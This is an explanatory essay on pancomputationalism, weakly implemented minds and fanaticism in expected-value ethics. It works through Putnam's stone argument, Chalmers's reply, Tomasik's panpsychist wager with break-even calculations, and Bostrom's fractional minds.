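# Pancomputationalism, weakly implemented minds and fanaticism in expected-value ethics

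## What are pancomputationalism, weakly implemented minds and fanaticism?

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, including stones, rivers and planetary systems as well as laptops and brains. Philosophers mostly debate it as a technical question about what separates a calculator from a rock. It becomes morally relevant when combined with computationalism, the view that having a mind, or an experience, consists in carrying out the right computation. If both views are true, ordinary matter may hold enormous numbers of minds, or things faintly like minds, and some of them may be doing well or badly.

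A common ethical method for deciding what to do about this, especially among people who compare ways of doing good on a large scale, is to add up the welfare at stake and multiply it by the probability that the welfare is real. If the amounts are large enough, this method can rank a very improbable benefit above a certain one. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for the thesis that such a benefit should rank higher. The term describes a position about risk, not the temperament of the people who hold it.

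### What it takes to carry out a computation

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, states computationalism precisely as the claim that there is some class of automata such that anything that implements one of them has a mind. An automaton is an abstract machine defined by a list of states and rules for which state follows which. Part of the view's appeal is that any material with the right causal structure would do, whether silicon or nerve cells. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, adds that computationalism is also attractive because it seems to pick out a modest set of conscious things (whatever runs the right algorithm) and to leave out rivers and solar systems. Pancomputationalism puts this second advantage in doubt.

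Philosophers call the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out "implementation". On the simplest account, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, a system implements a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Whenever the system passes from physical state *p* to physical state *q*, the computation's rules must lead from the state that *p* stands for to the state that *q* stands for.

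*Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a stone warming in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Compare the stone with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1, and only switches from one to the other at each step. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the stone goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, as the machine would. By the simple mapping account, the stone has implemented the machine.

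Most people feel that something has gone wrong here. On the simple account, the stone itself does the computing, which is a stronger claim than the harmless one that a computer can simulate a stone. A meteorologist can simulate a hurricane on a computer without anyone inferring that the hurricane is a computer.

### Putnam's claim and the standard reply

Putnam later took the same idea much further. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system realises (his word for "implements") every abstract finite automaton. A system is open if outside influences affect it, as they affect practically everything.

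Putnam's proof assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times, because radiation from natural clocks keeps altering it. Suppose a stone is observed from 12:00 to 12:07, and the period is divided into seven one-minute stretches. Let s1 be the set of total states the stone passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s7. To match the stone to a machine that alternates between states A and B, we group s1, s3, s5 and s7 as *a*, and s2, s4 and s6 as *b*. Over the seven minutes the stone goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which matches the machine's sequence ABABABA. The same procedure works for other ordinary objects and, with finer slices and a different grouping, for any other automaton that takes no input.

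Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. An object can implement such an automaton only if it responds to inputs in the right way. But he argued that any object that does so implements every automaton with the same pattern of responses, however different their inner workings.

Others reached similar conclusions before and after Putnam's book, with less formal arguments. Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water and asked whether its many microscopic events might, by chance, run a human program for a moment. John Searle held that, under a suitable interpretation, the molecules of his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. Putnam and Searle meant their arguments as objections to computationalism, but a reader can also take them as evidence that minds are everywhere.

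The standard reply is that implementing a computation takes more than passing through the right sequence of states. Chalmers requires the transitions to hold counterfactually, so that if the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would go on to *b*. The warming stone fails this test because if it were at temperature T in the evening, it would cool. It also fails a causal test, because the sun makes it reach T+1, not its being at T. In addition, an automaton's rules usually cover states that never come up on a given run, and Putnam's mapping gives these no physical counterpart. The stone matches only a trace of the machine, which is a record of a single run. Nobody supposes that a videotape of someone's life thinks, although it would match a trace of that person in much the same way.

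Requiring the right counterfactuals rules out less than one might expect, as Chalmers himself showed. He proves that every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, counterfactuals included. A clock is any part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position it has, such as marks on a rock. The clock provides the reliable transitions, and the spare dial positions correspond to the states that the actual run leaves out.

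The states of a brain have parts that affect one another, whereas the states in Putnam's proof are single undivided items. Chalmers therefore proposes automata whose every state is a list of components, and he requires a separate physical region for each component, with the right dependencies among them. An object could still imitate such an automaton if each component recorded everything that all the components had done before. But an imitation with only three components would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps, which is impossible for a stone.

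This reply has wide support, but Schweizer, who defends the simple mapping account, objects in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that the causal requirement excludes clear cases of computing. When a person works through a Turing machine's steps with pencil and paper, no row of marks causes the next, yet this is about as clear a case of computation as there is. The example seems less damaging than Schweizer thinks. If the first row had been different, a careful person would have written a different second row, so the second row does depend reliably on the first, through the person.

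In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes a more promising argument than Putnam's full claim, arguing only that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a program's run. A trace would be enough for a mind if experience depended only on what actually happens in a system. One reason to take that idea seriously is that if a surgeon cut a currently idle connection in your brain, some facts about what your brain would do in other circumstances would change, but it is hard to believe that your present experience would change too. Chalmers mentions a puzzle of this kind from Tim Maudlin and says that it needs separate treatment.

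### Limited and unlimited pancomputationalism

Pancomputationalism can mean two very different theses. Unlimited pancomputationalism holds that every physical system carries out every computation, or at least that every sufficiently complex system carries out a vast range of unrelated ones. Putnam's and Searle's arguments concern this form. According to The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone who writes on the philosophy of computation regards it as very bad, because saying that something computes would then be trivial.

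Limited pancomputationalism holds only that every system carries out some computation, and that objective facts about the system determine which one. This view is much harder to avoid, because if computing is a matter of causal structure, then anything with causal structure computes something. Chalmers accepts that every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and that most implement one with two. He adds that only a small fraction of physical systems implement any given complex automaton. So on the limited view, a stone computes in the same sense as a brain, but its computation is very simple.

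Some philosophers want to rule out even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanistic account, on which only a mechanism with the function of computing counts as a computer. It also describes a stricter mapping account by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, on which a physical state must carry no more information about the course of the computation than the computational state does. The stone fails this condition because you can tell from its temperature whether it is at the first 0 or the second, which you can't tell from the symbol 0 alone.

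The choice among these accounts matters outside the philosophy of computation. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the former Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, asks how the restrictions needed to avoid extreme pancomputationalism narrow the range of things that could be conscious, and treats the question as relevant to setting priorities. On the number of minds, Chalmers is willing to say that one piece of matter could hold two, just as one computer can run two programs at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, regards such cases as a threat to the thesis that the right computation is enough for a mind.

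### Two sources of hidden welfare

If computationalism is true, welfare might be present in matter that seems lifeless in two quite different ways.

One source is very simple processes, each of which counts for very little. *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, compares a hand that jerks back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. Described abstractly enough, both systems withdraw if a certain condition holds. Tomasik does not deny that the reflex involves astronomically more underlying detail, but he can find no sharp line below which a process becomes too simple to matter at all. He treats consciousness and suffering as matters of degree, so a proton's repulsion might have a minute share of whatever makes pain bad. He calls his position a computational panpsychism.

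This proposal needs only the limited form of pancomputationalism, because it claims that a proton's own small computation counts, not that a proton implements a human mind. Its weak point is the inference that because no sharp line marks where value begins, even the simplest systems must have some. The lack of a sharp minimum size for a heap of sand, for example, doesn't make a single grain a small heap.

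The other source is weakly implemented minds. Here the computation is rich, perhaps the same one a human brain carries out, but the physical system carries it out only partly, faintly, or under a contrived interpretation. Hinckfuss's pail would be an example if it ran a human program for an instant. So would a stone under a mapping like Putnam's, if such a mapping counts at all.

That assumption requires implementation to come in degrees. If implementation is all or nothing, a stone that fails Chalmers's conditions does not implement a human mind at all. Another essay by Tomasik on Reducing Suffering suggests weighing rival interpretations of the same system by their simplicity, their reliability and how well they hold up counterfactually. An interpretation of a laptop as running a spreadsheet would score high. An interpretation of a stone as running a human mind would score extremely low,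 since nearly all the complexity would be in the mapping. The score might still be above zero, and the moral weight of such a mind, meaning how much it counts as a fraction of one ordinary human mind over the same time, would then be tiny but not zero.

If taken strictly, the standard reply to Putnam therefore rules out weakly implemented minds in stones and pails, but it does not rule out the simple processes.

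Both ideas differ from the form of panpsychism that philosophers most often debate, which is a claim about the intrinsic nature of matter. Physicists describe an electron by its behaviour, such as how it repels other electrons and how its mass and charge determine its motion in an electric field. Many panpsychists argue that something must underlie this behaviour, and they propose that it is an extremely simple kind of experience. On their view, this experience is part of the electron's intrinsic nature and does not depend on any mapping from physical states to computational ones. A computationalist, by contrast, would expect the same experience from any material organised in the same way. So a panpsychist may deny that a computer running the right program has a unified mind, and a computationalist may deny that a lone electron feels anything.

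Neither view alone implies that anything has welfare, because a being might have experiences that are never pleasant or unpleasant. Tomasik adds the missing premise by treating suffering, like consciousness, as a matter of degree. Someone who thinks that pleasure and pain require special mechanisms could accept that all of nature has experiences and still think that almost none of it has welfare.

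### Expected value, the total view and fanaticism

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities. Charity A will certainly save one life, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives, compared with 1 for A. A donor who maximises expected value gives to B, knowing that the money will probably achieve nothing.

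A donor also needs some way to value whole outcomes. One option is the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. Imagine a village of 100 people whose lives each contain 80 units of welfare, and a town of 1,000 people whose lives each contain 10. The village totals 8,000 units and the town 10,000, so on the total view the town is the better outcome, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the village. Many lives with a little welfare each can therefore outweigh a few lives with much more. Bad lives count as negative amounts in the sum.

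Adding up welfare in this way assumes that it belongs to separate individuals, who are easy to identify when they are villagers. Tomasik sums over the parts of physical systems because he has found no better approach, but he concedes that this one is "ultimately misguided", since the universe isn't divided into isolated pieces.

Fanaticism, which some authors call recklessness, is the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than a sure good. It holds for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, even if the alternative to winning the gamble is getting nothing. In the donor's case, the alternative to Charity A could be a Charity Z that has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 lives. Z's expected value is again 10 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value will choose Z and let one person die for a practically nil chance of success.

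Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism. A probability *p* of a good worth *U* has expected value *p* × *U*, which exceeds a sure good worth *u* whenever *U* is greater than *u*/*p*. If *p* is one in a million and *u* is one life, *U* must be more than a million lives. The total view sets no upper limit on value, since one can always add another happy life.

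People can also arrive at fanaticism without calculating expected values. Suppose you have one year left to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Most people would accept. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999 squared, which is only about 0.1% less likely, and keeps multiplying the years by ten for the same proportional loss of probability. After ten trades you have ten billion years at better than 99%. After some 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the day. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because it is 0.1% less likely. Philosophers call it timidity when someone would refuse such a trade no matter how large the gain.

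## How can a small credence outweigh everything else?

The donor who picks Charity Z multiplies a near-zero chance by 10^27 lives and gets a higher expected value than that of one certain rescue. Applying the same multiplication to stones and clouds of gas produces an argument that Tomasik calls the panpsychist wager. The name recalls Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it reasonable to live as a believer. The panpsychist wager needs five premises.

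1. There is some probability *p*, above zero, that ordinary matter holds weakly implemented minds, or simple processes with a faint welfare of their own.
2. If it does, each of these has some weight *w*, also above zero.
3. Their number, *N*, is enormous.
4. Welfare adds up, so *N* minds of weight *w* matter as much as *N* × *w* ordinary minds.
5. We should set our priorities by expected value.

Call the number of ordinary minds *M*, and count the welfare of each as one unit. The expected welfare in ordinary matter is then *p* × *w* × *N* units, and it exceeds the welfare of ordinary minds if

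*p* × *w* × *N* > *M*.

Dividing both sides by *N* gives *p* × *w* > *M*/*N*, so *M*/*N* is the break-even point. If there were 100 people and a million weak minds, the break-even point would be 1 in 10,000. A credence of 10% and a weight of one hundredth would pass it, because their product is 1 in 1,000, but a credence of 1% and a weight of one thousandth would fall short, with a product of 1 in 100,000.

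The formula measures how much welfare is at stake, good or bad, but not how much anyone can do about it, which a real decision would also depend on. It does show why ordinary scepticism is a weak defence against the wager. Doubting that stones have welfare only makes *p* small, and the wager still succeeds unless *p* × *w* is below *M*/*N*.

### Atoms and the people alive today

Tomasik compares the roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe with the roughly 10^10 people on Earth. The break-even point is 10^10 divided by 10^80, or 10^-70. He applies this figure to the weight alone, arguing that if a hydrogen atom has more than 10^-70 times the sentience of a person, there is more hydrogen suffering than human suffering. He adds that the figure might need adjusting for how badly the people are suffering, since someone in great pain counts for far more than someone with an itch.

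If we are unsure whether atoms have any welfare, the product of credence and weight has to pass the same threshold. With a credence of one in a thousand that they do, and a weight of 10^-50 if they do, the product is 10^-53. Multiplying that by 10^80 atoms gives the equivalent of 10^27 people, about 10^17 times the Earth's present population.

The same calculation applies to insects and bacteria. There are about 10^19 insects, so they outweigh people once *p* × *w* for an insect passes 10^-9. For the Earth's 10^30 or so bacteria, the threshold is 10^-20. The calculation also works within a single human body, which contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If *p* × *w* for an atom were above roughly 10^-28, your atoms would have more expected welfare at stake than you do. This version needs no assumptions about the size of the universe, and it is fairer than Tomasik's comparison, which sets the atoms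 of the whole observable universe against the people of one planet.

The size of *N* depends partly on what we count as a system. A hydrogen atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and the Planck length, below which the ordinary notion of distance is thought to stop applying, is about 10^-35 metres. About 10^75 cubes one Planck length wide would therefore fit inside the atom. If each cube counted as a separate system, *N* would rise to 10^155 and the break-even point would fall to 10^-145. A critic can fairly reply that dividing the same matter into more systems doesn't create more value. On that view, *w* has to fall as fast as *N* rises, and the finer count adds nothing. A large *N* therefore means little until someone specifies what counts as one system and why.

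Doubts about whether the atoms exist make much less difference. Tomasik considers the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, which might compute physics in detail only where somebody looks. Most of the atoms we believe in would then not exist. But even if we were 99% sure of this, the expected number of atoms would still be 10^78, and the break-even point would only move from 10^-70 to 10^-68.

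### Atoms and a long future

The present human population is easy to outweigh, but many people who reason by expected value care most about the people who might live in the future, and there could be a great many of them. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^58 human lives could exist if minds can run on computers.

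We can't compare 10^58 lives directly with 10^80 atoms, because one is a total over a very long time and the other is a count at a single moment. To compare them, we need to convert both to years. If each life lasts a century, 10^58 lives come to 10^60 life-years. If 10^80 atoms last ten billion years, they come to 10^90 atom-years. The break-even point is then 10^-30, which is 10^40 times harder to reach than before, though still extremely small.

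Bostrom's figure is the number of lives that could exist. Newberry estimates the expected number, which is far lower, at about 10^30. In the largest of his separate scenarios, digital people spread through all the galaxies within reach and live 10^54 lives over about a trillion years. The table below gives the break-even point for each estimate, assuming that a life lasts a century and the atoms last ten billion years (a trillion in Newberry's largest scenario).

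| Ordinary minds | Their total | Atoms | Break-even *p* × *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 10^10 people | 10^80 atoms | 10^-70 |
| Expected future lives | 10^32 life-years | 10^90 atom-years | 10^-58 |
| Digital people in all reachable galaxies | 10^56 life-years | 10^92 atom-years | 10^-36 |
| Lives that could exist, on Bostrom's estimate | 10^60 life-years | 10^90 atom-years | 10^-30 |

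The second row probably favours the atoms too much. Newberry gives 10^45 lives for a future in which biological people settle the reachable galaxies, and he argues that it would be unduly sceptical to think such travel close to impossible. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that future would contribute 10^39 expected lives, a billion times his total. The last row has the opposite bias, because it multiplies the atoms' welfare by a probability but treats the 10^58 lives as certain. A fair comparison would apply probabilities to both sides, which would lower the break-even point below 10^-30.

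The wager is hard to escape by doubting computationalism, because both sides depend on it. Most of the 10^58 lives are digital, and computationalism is the usual reason to expect digital people to have experiences. The case for weakly implemented minds also relies on it, so someone who lowers *p* by doubting computationalism must also lower the expected number of digital lives. If computationalism has a probability of one half, it halves the expected value on both sides and cancels out. Without digital people, Bostrom's estimate falls to 10^35 lives, or 10^37 life-years, and the break-even point drops to 10^-53. A sceptic who wants to keep the large future but dismiss the stones therefore has to object to something more specific than computationalism, such as the idea that implementation comes in degrees.

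### The far future of empty space

It is possible to hold that an atom's weight is below all of these figures. Tomasik grants that people would then matter more than atoms at present, but he argues that physics still wins in the long run because it goes on for longer. He generously lets intelligent computation continue for 10^200 years, the longest estimate of how long it would take all protons and neutrons to decay. Space would still contain a little energy after that, about 10^-9 joules per cubic metre, and on a common picture of quantum physics short-lived particles would keep appearing in it and vanishing again. Tomasik stops the clock at 10^10^10^56 years, an estimate of how long such fluctuations would take to produce a new big bang. (If he didn't stop it somewhere, the total would be infinite, which brings problems of its own.)

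That number is 10^10^10^56, a 1 followed by 10^10^56 zeros. Dividing it by 10^200 removes only 200 of those zeros. Filling the intelligent era with 10^60 minds, or even 10^1,000, makes no noticeable difference either. According to Tomasik, the fluctuations would dominate even if the probability that a pair of these passing particles is conscious were one in 10^10^10^55.

The comparison leaves out some full minds, however. If fluctuations continue for that long, they should occasionally assemble a complete brain by chance, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Tomasik estimates that the first one would take about 10^10^50 years to appear. He points out that such brains would vastly outnumber all the minds that civilisations could create, so fluctuations would matter most even to someone who cared only about human minds. But if a full mind appears every 10^10^50 years or so, the faint fluctuations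 outweigh the full minds only when *p* × *w* is above roughly one in 10^10^50. The probability that Tomasik considers sufficient is far smaller than that, so on his own figures someone with so low a credence should care most about the complete brains.

The fluctuations also might not happen. Tomasik reports a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations require systems that are out of equilibrium, and so do not occur in space that has become empty and quiet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has endorsed the idea. Tomasik concedes that his long-run argument would be weaker if Carroll were right, although ordinary matter would still outnumber minds in the meantime.

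Carroll's proposal, though, changes almost nothing for someone who simply maximises expected value. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that he is right. Multiplying by the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance removes only three zeros from a number with 10^10^56 of them. You would still have to put the fluctuations ahead of everything that happens while there are stars, because of a theory you think is almost certainly false. Tomasik does not go that far. He stresses how likely our cosmology is to change, and says that we should generally avoid policies that depend sensitively on particular assumptions of this kind.

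### A small credence or a small weight

Only the product of *p* and *w* enters the formula, so a tiny credence and a tiny weight have the same effect on the result. But they pose different problems, and only a tiny credence makes the argument fanatical.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that a hydrogen atom matters as much as a person, and that otherwise it doesn't matter at all. Ben is practically certain that an atom matters, but only 10^-20 times as much as a person. Both get the same expected total for the 10^80 atoms, equivalent to 10^60 people.

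If Anna puts the atoms first, she will almost certainly have neglected people for nothing. She is in the same position as the donor who chose Charity Z, and the obvious thing to question is her attitude to long shots. Ben is practically certain that the atoms contain as much welfare as 10^60 people, in very small pieces, so he is not taking a long shot. In his case, we should question whether small pieces of welfare add up in that way. The town of 1,000 modest lives and the village of 100 excellent ones raise the same question with far less extreme numbers.

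Suppose Anna and Ben both treat any probability below one in a billion as zero. Anna can then go back to helping people, but Ben's conclusion stays the same because it never depended on a small probability. Other rules that only affect how we respond to risk wouldn't change his conclusion either, since at a credence of 1 there is no risk to respond to. To avoid putting the atoms first, Ben would have to change his mind about what has value, for example by denying that atoms have any welfare or that welfare adds up without limit.

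Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a case like Ben's that doesn't involve atoms. They consider a range of possible artificial minds, some as simple as an insect or even a thermostat, others with more computing power than all of present humanity. Larger minds cost more to build and have more welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than cost, we get the most welfare by building vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, by building a few giant ones.

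Suppose that a mind using *c* units of resources has welfare *c*^*a*. A budget of *B* units supports *B*/*c* such minds, with a total welfare of *B* × *c*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is less than 1, the total rises as *c* shrinks. For example, if *a* is one half, a mind that uses a millionth of the resources of a human-sized one has a thousandth of its welfare. The resources for one human-sized mind could therefore support a million tiny minds with a thousand times as much welfare in total. The smallest minds then take priority over everyone else, even though no gamble is involved.

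Tomasik makes a looser argument to the same effect. He argues that a function on an interval usually has its largest value at one end, so most suffering is probably at either the smallest scale or the largest. This is a weak reason, because plenty of functions peak in the middle. For example, if minds need a certain amount of machinery before they have any welfare, the total is zero at the small end. Shulman and Bostrom are more careful. They allow that there could be a threshold near the human level, which might arise naturally if our concept of well-being is anchored in human experience. But they think such a threshold would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence from an impartial point of view.

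They also mention a reason to think that *p* is not tiny, at least for very simple machines. Extremely minimal systems seem to satisfy many theories of consciousness that are precise enough to program. This reasoning doesn't extend to stones, since somebody would have built these systems to meet the theory's conditions. But it suggests that someone who accepts such a theory may end up closer to Ben than to Anna.

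Most people would be unsure about both numbers, and then the two problems can combine. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that an atom has a weight of 10^-40, a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has a weight of 10^-10, and otherwise that it has none. The first possibility adds 5 × 10^-41 to the expected weight, and the second adds 10^-22. Nearly all the expected weight therefore comes from something she considers almost impossible.

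Whether this matters depends on what Clara compares the atoms with. Against the people alive today, the break-even point is 10^-70, and the likelier possibility easily passes it on its own. If she then puts the atoms first, her problem is about adding up small amounts, like Ben's. Against Bostrom's 10^58 lives, the break-even point is 10^-30. The likelier possibility falls well short of this, so she has to rely on the one-in-a-trillion chance, which makes her case like Anna's. The same beliefs can therefore lead to a fanatical argument in one comparison and not in the other. One way to tell whether an argument is fanatical is to leave out the very unlikely possibilities and see whether the conclusion still holds.

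### Where the wager came from

Tomasik's own views started out closer to Anna's and moved towards Ben's. He first came across panpsychism in the summer of 2006, in a 1992 article by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. The article is mainly about whether we can compare one person's welfare with another's. Ng argues that people resist such comparisons because they assume souls exist. He thinks that once we give up that assumption, we should accept the comparisons, find utilitarianism compelling, and expect that machines could be conscious.

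Tomasik asked in an email reply whether giving panpsychism any probability above zero might significantly affect our expected-value calculations. If every chunk of matter larger than one litre were conscious, he wrote, nonliving consciousness would exceed living consciousness by many orders of magnitude. He did not discount a rock's consciousness for being faint, so in effect the wager had a small *p* but no small *w*. He also objected that we have no idea what would be good or bad for a rock, though he later came to think this objection too quick.

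Another reason for caution was that people can invent any number of Pascal-style wagers, each making a different remote possibility outweigh everything else. Tomasik considers such arguments brittle because the next discovery could easily overturn them. He changed his mind about this one when it stopped looking like a possibility picked at random. During 2014 he moved towards the computational panpsychism he now defends, and the importance of physics seemed to follow from that view, together with standard cosmology and the belief that larger amounts of suffering matter more. This largely answers the complaint that the hypothesis is arbitrary, at least for someone who shares his view of consciousness. It also makes the argument depend more on *w* than on *p*, because he now thinks it plausible that atoms matter a little, and the conclusion depends on how little. He still says that he does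 not fully embrace the conclusion emotionally.

Bostrom may have had a similar idea. Tomasik recalls the researcher Anders Sandberg mentioning in an email exchange that Bostrom had mused about whether tiny consciousness in physics, though perhaps unlikely, might dominate a utilitarian's calculations. This second-hand report of a passing thought is not evidence that Bostrom accepts the argument. Unlike Tomasik's 2006 email, the thought combines a small credence with a small weight.

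### From panpsychism to weakly implemented minds

Tomasik presents all this as an argument about panpsychism. The break-even formula applies unchanged to weakly implemented minds, and would also apply to the kind of panpsychism on which experience is part of an electron's intrinsic nature, because it doesn't depend on why matter has welfare. But the numbers that go into the formula can't be reused from one view to another.

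The credence that stones contain human minds differs from the credence that simple processes have faint welfare, because Chalmers's conditions give reason to doubt only the first. The weights of the two possibilities also differ, since each is small for a different reason.

The largest difference is in *N*. Tomasik counts atoms, each with one behaviour of its own, but under contrived interpretations a single stone might implement a great many things at once. We divided the history of Putnam's stone into seven one-minute stretches. Labelling each stretch A or B gives 2^7, or 128, possible labellings, each matching a different run of a two-state machine. With 1,000 stretches there are about 10^301 labellings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost none of them would match anything like a mind. But if some did, and if each counted separately, *N* would keep growing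 as we divided the stone's history more finely, and the total would depend on how quickly *w* shrinks as the labellings become more contrived.

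## How much would a weakly implemented mind have to count?

If the weight of each labelling of Putnam's stone halves whenever the number of labellings doubles, the stone's total weight stays the same. The wager works only if the weights shrink more slowly than that, or at least are not too small once all the labellings have been counted.

Nobody has a way to measure such a weight. People have proposed deriving it from how reliably a system runs a program, how closely the system resembles things we call conscious, or how much information it takes to find the mind in it. These methods can give answers for the same stone that differ by billions of orders of magnitude.

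### Fractional minds in unreliable machines

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that a physical system can contain a fraction of a mind. He assumes a form of computationalism and imagines a computer built from unreliable parts, running a program that would give an ordinary computer an experience. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Bostrom's gate gives the correct output with probability 0.99 and the wrong one with probability 0.01. These probabilities are part of how the gate normally works, so a wrong output doesn't mean that it has broken.

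Most runs on such a machine contain an error. Over 1,000 operations, the chance that every output is correct is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Suppose one run happens to have no errors, so the machine passes through exactly the states a reliable computer would have. Does the machine have the experience?

Bostrom imagines a series of machines, each with slightly less reliable gates than the last. The first has reliable gates and certainly runs the program, while the last runs no program because its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, even if they look right by luck. It seems implausible that a tiny increase in randomness somewhere in between would remove the whole experience. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, because every piece depends on equally unreliable gates. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the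 same, and that a machine might have 0.85 of a mind. A pain reduced to 0.3 of its full quantity would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

This comparison assumes that two identical brains have two experiences rather than sharing one. Bostrom defends the assumption by arguing that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere. If so, and if identical experiences counted only once, hurting someone would not add to the world's pain. The wager needs the same assumption. If hydrogen atoms had experiences but identical ones counted only once, *N* would fall from 10^80 to the number of different experiences a hydrogen atom can have, which might be small.

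Bostrom's argument also supports the wager by giving a reason to think that implementation comes in degrees. One could object that it is indeterminate whether a half-reliable machine runs the program. Bostrom replies that we could still adopt fractional numbers to make a blunt concept more precise. That may be so, but a number we adopt for precision supports a moral conclusion less strongly than an amount we discover.

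Even if we accept the fractions, they don't apply to stones, because they reflect how far each gate's output depends on its input. A mapping like Putnam's lacks that dependence, so the stone belongs at the random end of the series, where Bostrom says there is no mind. Bostrom's engineers also settle what each voltage means before the run, which then happens to go right, whereas the stone's interpreter chooses the meanings afterward to fit what happened.

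The particles in a stone do affect one another, so a defender of the wager might place the stone just short of the random end. But Bostrom gives no formula for how fast the quantity falls near that end, and a nearly random machine would almost never complete the run. Even with gates that are 99% reliable, the chance of getting a million operations right is about 1 in 10^4,365. If 10^80 such machines each made one attempt, we should expect all of them to fail.

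The argument offers even less support for welfare in simple processes. Bostrom says that a single logic gate or memory cell computes something far too simple for experience, so doubling every gate in a computer one by one would add no experience. On his view, a second experience starts to appear only when the duplicated part is extensive enough to have had an experience of its own. The fractional experiences he describes are fractions of a rich mind's experience, and a proton doesn't run the program for such a mind.

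### Closeness to the concept of consciousness

Tomasik sets weights much more generously. He discussed his approach with Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was investigating which kinds of beings it should care about. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the two agreed that consciousness is physical, that it depends on what a system does, and that no sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest. They disagreed about whether a system's degree of consciousness can be zero.

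Tomasik pictures a concept as a cluster of examples in a space with many dimensions. A thing's fit with the concept corresponds to the inverse of its distance from the centre of the cluster. A turtle might fit the concept "mammal" at 0.1%. A human might fit "conscious" at 99%, and an electron at 0.01%. No distance in this space is infinite, so nothing has a fit of exactly zero. If moral weight follows fit, then everything has some moral weight.

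The 0.01% is only an illustration, and Tomasik has no numerical estimate of how much an electron matters. But if we took 0.01% as an atom's weight, it would be 10^66 times the weight at which all atoms together would count as much as the people alive today.

Muehlhauser thinks that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. The concept of furniture has fuzzy edges too, but he would not call an electron furniture even to a very small degree. In his other example, it would be odd to tell someone fond of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that sea slugs are such architecture "at least a little bit" and therefore deserve a little of the same fondness. He suggests that Tomasik's panpsychism is just one uninformative case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

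Tomasik accepts this as a point about ordinary speech. He thinks poor fits become important only for an agent that maximises something, such as a table maximiser, whose only goal is for as many tables as possible to exist. This agent has to decide how far an electron counts as a table. If an electron counts even slightly, there might be enough electrons to matter more than all the tables the agent could build. Tomasik suggests that we expect a table maximiser to ignore electrons only because we don't picture it facing an extreme enough choice. If it had to choose between one table and a universe with so many electrons that writing the number requires special notation, the answer would be less clear. Similarly, a maximiser of Ukrainian brutalism might favour sea slugs if there were enough of them.

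The example shows that a maximiser needs a rule for borderline cases, but the rule needn't give electrons any weight. An agent that counts something as a table only if it can hold a plate off the floor would keep building tables however many electrons we offered it, and its goal would be consistent.

Tomasik's result also depends heavily on his choice to weight systems by their inverse distance from the centre of the concept "conscious". Under this rule, a system 1,000 units away gets a weight of one thousandth. It would get about 10^-301 if weight halved with every unit of distance, and nothing if weight fell in a straight line to zero at 100 units. None of these rules gives a more distant system more weight than a closer one, so we can't choose between them by judging which things are more like conscious beings. Those judgements therefore don't settle the size of the weight, which the wager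 depends on.

Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About*, gives another argument for weights that never quite reach zero. A human brain that lost its capacity for language would keep some of its moral value. We could go on removing capacities one at a time until what remained mattered about as little as a rock, and he sees no step at which "the lights go out". The brain's value must therefore come from many small components. He allows, however, that the components may interact, in which case one of them on its own may be worth nothing. A single bicycle spoke, for example, is useless for transport by itself, even though a bicycle can lose its bell and lights and still be ridden.

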